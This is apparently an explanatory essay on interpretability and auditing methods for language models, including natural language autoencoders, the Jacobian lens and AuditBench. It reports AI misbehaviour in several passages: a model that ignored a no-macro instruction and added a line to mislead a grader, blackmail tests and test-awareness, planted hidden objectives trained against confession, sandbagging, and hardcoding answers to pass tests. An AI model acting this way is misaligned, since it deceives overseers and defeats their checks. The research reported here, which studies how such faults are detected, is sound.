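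Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and describes what it imagines a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The finished tools reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

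An NLA can suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. The discovery is good evidence for the explanations because the researchers could check the training data without the NLA.

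### Why the text needn't be true

An NLA relies on its training objective rather than on a speaker's sincerity. The verbaliser is rewarded only for helping the reconstructor, so training doesn't reward it for concealing information the model might withhold, or for telling the truth. If it wrote "mouse" for every activation about rabbits and "rabbit" for every activation about mice, the reconstructor could learn the reversed code and the loss would be just as low, for the same reason that an alarm wired in reverse carried a full bit of information.

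The objective doesn't require readable text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the first stage, some verbalisers ended up producing gibberish while the FVE continued to rise. The first stage and a penalty for moving too far from the style learned there keep the explanations in ordinary English.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and a false description can be enough. An experiment in Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, supports this. It used one NLA's reconstructor to compare pairs of explanations, selecting the one that produced a vector closer to the real activation. This method selected the activation's own explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When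 the alternative was fluent but changed one claim to something false, it selected the activation's own explanation only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

That test relied on the original explanation being true, which is often doubtful, and it covered only 35 such cases from a single NLA. Still, the judge could compare each version with the real activation, which no human reader can do.

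A private code between the verbaliser and reconstructor doesn't seem to be the main problem. In Denamganaï's experiment, rewording an explanation changed the result by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks for such a code by scoring the explanations with an independent reconstructor that could not have learned the pair's conventions.

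The objective can also fail to reward information that is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example that we can picture as a compass. An activation of length 1 is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't help the reconstructor, because east and west average to zero. The lowest expected error is

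2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Here μ is zero with or without the explanation, so the error is 2 either way. Lek and colleagues therefore built a version that rewards a text for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations. In three models, it kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

### How often the explanations are wrong

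Lek and colleagues measured usefulness by having a language model answer questions about a source text using only the NLA's explanation. They measured error by having another model compare each claim in the explanation with the source. The table shows their results for four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Model under study | Properties of the text identified | Real continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation these claims take up |
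|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can be useful even when it is mostly wrong. In one example, the source text gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three different names as the real one, all invented, but a reader can still tell from it that the source is about somebody's real name.

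A correct claim that the model was planning a particular rhyme would count as unsupported if the text so far didn't imply it, so these percentages are not error rates for what an NLA reveals about a model's thinking. They do show that a single detail deserves little weight.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a substantial rate of false claims in the NLAs for Claude models, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models using the same method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

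In explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking individual claims.

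Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for recurring themes. However, they established these patterns only for claims about the text, and auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the text, and nobody knows whether recurrence is as good a sign of truth for claims about the model as it is for claims about the text.

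In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an NLA's explanation can be used to tell if a misleading hint caused a model's mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. They then removed the misleading mark and asked again to check whether it had caused the mistake. Another language model tried to determine the same thing from the NLA's explanation. Its success stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of NLA training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In support, they cite a 2026 study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's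 behaviour.

NLAs did better at revealing what the model had inferred from a text. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the essay, for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This resembles the gap Gekhman and colleagues found between a model's activations and its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the explanations were useful because of Qwen's limitations as a reader.

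Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded statements a judge could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague instead, because vague claims are harder to contradict.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA also lets a researcher edit an activation by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of its second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The experiment then went as follows:

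1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. Run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, and subtract one result from the other to get a direction Δ.
3. Add Δ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength.
4. Let the model finish the couplet.

When the edit was strong enough, no couplets ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other couplets were odd or broke off into comments.

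This result shows that the reconstructor can turn a word into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the explanation was right about the original plan, because pushing the model towards "mouse" might change the rhyme whatever it had been planning. The explanation is more credible because earlier experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5 found signs of "rabbit" at the same point using another method.

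In another test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the model's activations and added the resulting direction to them, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random direction had a smaller effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed something that the choice depended on. But the original tendency to give even numbers is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

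### The words an activation makes likelier

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents the *Jacobian lens*, which is designed to list the words that an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later. The lens does not use a verbaliser, which could introduce fabricated details.

If we change one number in an activation slightly, the numbers in the last layer change too. A *Jacobian* is a table of these rates of change. In any one conversation, the table depends on what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

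J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

Here h_t is the activation at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. Suppose that raising a number by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and lowers it by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and −1, so the average is 1. The lens then applies the model's own last step, a table W that gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

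scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

The reading is right by construction only in the narrow sense that it lists the tokens the activation would favour on average, to the extent that small changes are a guide to large ones. A model with "spider" at the top of the list does not necessarily represent a spider. The basic lens has entries only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

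### From a spider to an ant

To test whether the model uses what the lens lists, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word's direction with another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens listed "soccer" just before the answer. After they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model named rugby.

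We should partly expect this, since the lens picks out directions that lead to words. A comparison with other directions is more informative. The researchers built a representation of each concept without the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

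The same directions affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readings at the model's middle layers included "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

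Swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect earlier in the network than swapping an answer such as "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", and swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

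A word can also appear in the reading without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the readings for both tasks, even though replacing it changed only the choice of author.

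A model can also have a variable that doesn't appear in the readings, so a missing word is poor evidence that the variable is absent. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, though no character count appeared in the readings. The count did appear when the model was asked how long a line was.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the *global workspace*, a theory of which brain activity becomes conscious in the sense of being available for speech and reasoning. The theory holds that separate specialised systems do most of the brain's processing, and a small part of it is broadcast to many of them at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version based on networks of neurons. This version predicts that the brain settles abruptly on one interpretation of an ambiguous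 input.

The researchers looked for something similar by mixing the input codes for two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. They don't claim that the model has the brain's feedback loops or separate processors, and take no position on whether it experiences anything. The narrower finding that matters here is that the lens shows some of the variables that a model can both put into words and use in reasoning, but leaves out many that it uses in other ways.

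### Did the model know it was a test?

Developers often test models in staged situations, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads emails revealing that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But one NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

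Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this against the model's real belief, because nobody can observe it. They test instead whether the NLA's readings change when the belief should change. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether any of them referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

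- *Tests and real use*: the readings flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, they flagged 2.
- *Steering*: the researchers added a direction that they had obtained by telling the model it was being tested. The readings flagged more transcripts on all six tests they tried, and fewer when the researchers subtracted it.
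- *Realism*: another model rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. The readings flagged the same share of transcripts or fewer on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results would be hard to account for if the explanations were unrelated to the activations. The steering result is the most direct evidence because it changes the activations without changing the original prompt. But the results fit at least two labels for the variable, "I am being tested" and "this text resembles a test". For example, someone can recognise an exam question in a newspaper without believing she is sitting the exam. Test questions are worded differently from real requests, and rewriting them changes both candidates together, so it doesn't show which one the variable tracks.

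Both flagged transcripts of real work were conversations about designing tests, so the readings matched the topic even though no test was taking place. This suggests that the readings may track talk of testing rather than whether the model is being tested, but two cases are too few to settle that. A better experiment would include many real users who paste in exam questions, and many tests that are identical to ordinary requests except for a private hint to the model that it is being tested.

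Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the percentage of transcripts the explanations flag means little. If each of 50 explanations independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, they would flag about 5% of transcripts. With a 1% chance, they would flag about 39%. On the blackmail test, the explanations flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned the test.

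Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to simply ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. The question could prompt it to reconsider the whole conversation and reach a new conclusion, and it might not answer honestly. The NLA avoids the second problem because its reward doesn't depend on the impression the model would try to give people. It only reduces the first. The verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, but it is itself a language model and could infer "test" from an activation that represents only "chemistry question with four options". Its ability to report the model's belief rather than its own guess is still unproven.

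The Jacobian lens provides evidence that doesn't depend on a verbaliser. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's readings before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such tokens and ran six prompts 30 times each. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

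The fall to 3% is partly a direct result of the method, because the experiment removed directions that make the model write words like "scenario" and "testing". The change in behaviour is stronger evidence. In some runs the model treated the threat of shutdown as real and acted accordingly, as expected if it no longer believed the situation was staged. Ruling out general damage to its judgement requires showing that removing the same number of unrelated directions has no such effect. In the great majority of runs the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising a test.

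Even this experiment doesn't settle which label is right. The 28 tokens include "fake" and "fictional" as well as "benchmark" and "testing", and a model could think Kyle's emails are invented without thinking anyone is assessing it. Removing each group of tokens separately would show which belief was holding the model back.

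## Tests on systems whose internal variables are known

Researchers can't look up whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they can't work out how often a tool that reports such beliefs is right. They can instead try the tool on a system whose internal variables they already know, and count its correct and incorrect reports. They know more about a program they wrote than about a network they trained, because they know how the program computes each variable but may be mistaken about what the network learned from its training examples.

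### A variable called "temperature"

People can easily mistake the name of a variable or routine in a program for evidence of what it does. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL without showing that the names were accurate. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A routine named UNDERSTAND would do the same thing if it were named G0034, and he suggested using a name like that to see whether anyone was still convinced that the routine understood anything.

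Suppose the sensor of a digital thermostat sends a current of 4 milliamps at 0 degrees and 20 milliamps at 50 degrees. The program then computes

temperature = (current − 4) × 50 / 16

A current of 10.4 milliamps gives a reading of 20 degrees. If a corroded joint lowers the current to 8.8 milliamps, the variable called "temperature" falls to 15, although the room is as warm as before.

Anyone who reads this program knows how it computes the variable and what the variable controls. Whether the variable tracks the temperature depends on the sensor, the wire and the sunlight, which are not in the program. But the variable's name shows what the programmer wanted it to stand for, which is a reason to call the 15 an error.

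### Units that carry more than their labels

Training can also give names to a network's internal variables. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the final answer from those concepts. For a photograph of an animal, a concept might be "dark fur" and the answer "cat". The name "dark fur" has some support, because people have labelled the fur in the training pictures and we can check how well the variable matches their labels.

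A unit can match its concept and still carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when the second part of the network uses soft values such as 0.85 instead of 0 or 1.

Suppose half of the dark animals are cats. A network that learns both parts together might give dark cats 0.95 for "dark fur" and dark dogs 0.85. Both values are correct after rounding, but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the soft values ĉ add for someone who already knows the hard values c:

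I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Among the dark animals, the hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and the soft value leaves none, so the soft value leaks 1 bit. If a user notices the 0.85 for a plainly black dog and corrects it to 1, the concept becomes more accurate, but the final answer becomes "cat".

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two scores to compare leakage in four designs, each trained once. The first score is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. The second is how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do. Both scores are zero if the predictions carry no extra information.

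| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (several numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that a network relies on its named variables. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts paths that bypass the concepts as a source of leakage.

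Leakage is also hard to measure, because someone has to train a classifier to extract the extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its estimates depended on the choice of classifier, even on artificial data.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the cat example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc remedy, and distinguishes a representation that keeps all the information about a concept from one that keeps only that information. Training a unit to predict "dark fur" rewards it for keeping information about dark fur, but doesn't stop it from keeping other information too.

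### Neuroscience on a games console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, from its overall design down to single transistors. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers, and recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

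The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. A good analysis should have produced a description like this.

| Method | What it found | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several types, including one that stores values | There is one physical type, and the differences come from the surrounding circuit |
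| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals did nothing, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few followed it closely | The five examples shown were not directly related to the brightness |
| Compare transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across large groups | Very simple interactions can produce this brain-like pattern |
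| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Several influences between regions | Some were real, but in Pitfall the method missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Matches with the clock and with the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

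Jonas and Kording think the transistors that followed the brightness were probably responding to differences between stages of the game. The removals were crude interventions, because a part can be necessary for a result without being specific to it. Nobody can type "Quebec" on a typewriter with a broken Q key, but the key is used for other words too. Jonas and Kording expect that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

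The six patterns were a partial success on the narrower question of what a variable tracks, since one of them did follow the clock. But the researchers recognised it by comparing the patterns with 25 known signals, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond differently to the same situation on different occasions, their circuits can stand in for one another, and their connections change with learning. He also argues that a brain's software is its hardware, whereas a chip runs any program it is given.

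Jonas and Kording agree that one should be careful about generalising from the chip, but point out that many of its differences from a brain ought to have made it easier to analyse. It is small, it has one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could record and alter everything. This answers objections about noise and size well, but it is less convincing about software, because the 6502 has no part specific to Donkey Kong when the game is stored elsewhere. If some region of the brain does specialise in faces, removing it could be more informative than removing a transistor. The study therefore proves that these methods can mislead, but not how often they do so in brains.

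### Networks made from programs

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, which is more like a language model than a chip is. Because the network is compiled from a known program, researchers know in advance which variables it has and where they are. The argument for using such networks is that a new method for finding variables should first be tested on a network whose variables are already known.

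Programs compiled this way have proved fairly easy to recover from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second network on pairs of programs and compiled weights. Given new weights, it reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of cases, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same way as the original. They attribute this success to the simple form of compiled weights, so the method may not work as well on a network that learned from examples.

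*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the test more realistic by using 85 networks trained to respond to swapped activations as a compiled program would, so that the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Another network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. A tool that searches for a network's important components can then be scored on the ones it finds and the ones it wrongly includes.

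These networks are still very small. The one based on GPT-2 has six layers and activations of 64 numbers. *Tracr* expresses doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because the training makes the known variables correct by the standard of activation swaps. It can show whether a tool agrees with that standard, but not whether the standard is good.

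### A word the model won't say

In larger models, researchers plant a variable by training. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based a test on the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, to give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without using it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

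They then tried to extract the word with and without access to the activations. The *logit lens* applies the model's last step directly to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a list of likely words. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few items from a large learned dictionary, many of which correspond to concepts people can recognise.

| Method | Uses activations | Found the word at least once in ten attempts | Correct attempts |
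|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | No | 0% | 0% |
| Ask with prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Make the reply begin "My secret word is" | No | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | No | 70% | 57.5% |
| Have another model guess from the hints | No | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | Yes | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75% | 35% |
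| SAE, five guesses | Yes | 55% | 35% |

With one guess per attempt, both internal methods did better than direct questions but much worse than a model that played the game. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to that model's success, since a system hiding an objective would not give hints about it. But the internal methods had help too, because the researchers chose to apply them at layer 32 after finding that the secret word often appeared there. An auditor who didn't know any of the words could not have chosen the layer that way.

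Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two other kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model follows an instruction hidden in a code, and another answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender. The gender model's answers usually look innocent, so they reveal less than hints in a word game. Methods that start the model's reply for it, or have it write the user's next message, worked best in all three settings. The logit lens and SAEs also helped a separate model guess the secrets, but less.

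### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A secret word is much simpler to look for than a tendency. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 tendencies in Llama 3.3, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each one in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total.

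The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one other tool, then made ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. "With a helper" in the table means another model wrote varied prompts for the tool.

| Additional tool | Uses activations | Success, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Start the reply, write the user's message, or continue plain text | No | 34.5–35.0% |
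| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Start the reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Write the user's message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Continue plain text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Push the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Pushing models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Whether the internal tools helped as a group depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Where the training had also penalised confessions, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

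Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed a specific law. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it used a helper to write the start of the model's replies, so internal access was not essential here either. The researchers had used this behaviour and five others while developing the tools, which may have inflated all of these scores.

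A tool can also display the right information without the agent recognising it. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the SAE listed items about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A low score therefore reflects both the tool and the agent, and a better investigator might do more with the same readings.

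Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could chat with models but had no access to their internals failed to identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Finding the reason behind the chocolate

The most elaborate planted objective is in a language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025. It involves *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers invented an Oxford study in which all reward models shared 52 strange preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and added documents about it to the language model's training text. They then trained the language model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

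Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Automated agents find it harder. To win, an agent must establish that the model knows that its habits exploit known errors in reward models, so noticing the chocolate is not enough.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias.

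This is the clearest advantage for internal access in any of these tests, but the agents still lost the game at least 85% of the time. The advantage disappeared when agents could search only the text in which the researchers had planted the invented study. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as nearly a distraction from this strategy. When agents also had the data from later stages of training, they tended to look there first, and NLAs helped again. SAEs didn't help in either case.

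The layer mattered here, as it did for the secret words. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had located a reward-model variable. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. This change is reasonable, but it probably benefits agents with NLAs most.

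Another problem is that the NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained whatever the model had learned about the invented study. Given an activation that represented only "chocolate in an omelette", the verbaliser might have added the study from its own weights. An auditor who wants to uncover the secret may not care, but in that case the explanation wouldn't show that the model was using what it had learned about the study when it wrote the recipe. Starting the verbaliser from a copy made before the planting would help to show whether the study came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights.

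### Are planted variables easier to find?

A 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after such training could infer the topic much better than one that relied on prompts. A tendency that develops gradually, from many kinds of text and reward, may leave no such trace.

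Adding unrelated training data can reduce the traces. Cywiński and colleagues had only 300 main training examples for the secret word and 500 for the user's gender. They feared that such small sets would make internal methods look unrealistically good, so they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

Models that learned a behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. Having them continue plain text, with a helper, succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs. These models had learned from 40,000 documents about a fictional AI system with the behaviour, so they may simply have been writing similar documents. If the training text never describes an unwanted tendency, a model has no such description to reproduce. In the hardest group in *AuditBench*, whose models were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary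 chat by more than 2.1 points.

Models with planted faults may be harder to diagnose in one respect, because researchers train them not to confess. An ordinary fault may be easy to find by asking the model about it. Researchers used an NLA to trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, a problem nobody had planted, and they could confirm the answer. But this is one success, and there is no count of the ordinary faults that the same tool missed.

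Researchers can also be wrong about what they have planted in a model. *AuditBench* reports that all its models show their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter standard before looking at the results. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Only 7 of the 13 *AuditBench* models it examined passed, so an auditing tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may not be at fault.

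Knowing a model's behaviour and training set doesn't establish what its internal variable is, even if the model passes. Training on conversations that favour Russia in policy discussions could teach a model loyalty to Russia, or only a way of writing about policy. An auditor who guesses "loyal to Russia" is marked correct in either case. The secret-word models are better understood, because when researchers asked them to give hints for any word, the models kept choosing the secret word. For a tendency such as loyalty, researchers would first have to find out which of the two descriptions fits the model, then score the auditors against that description.
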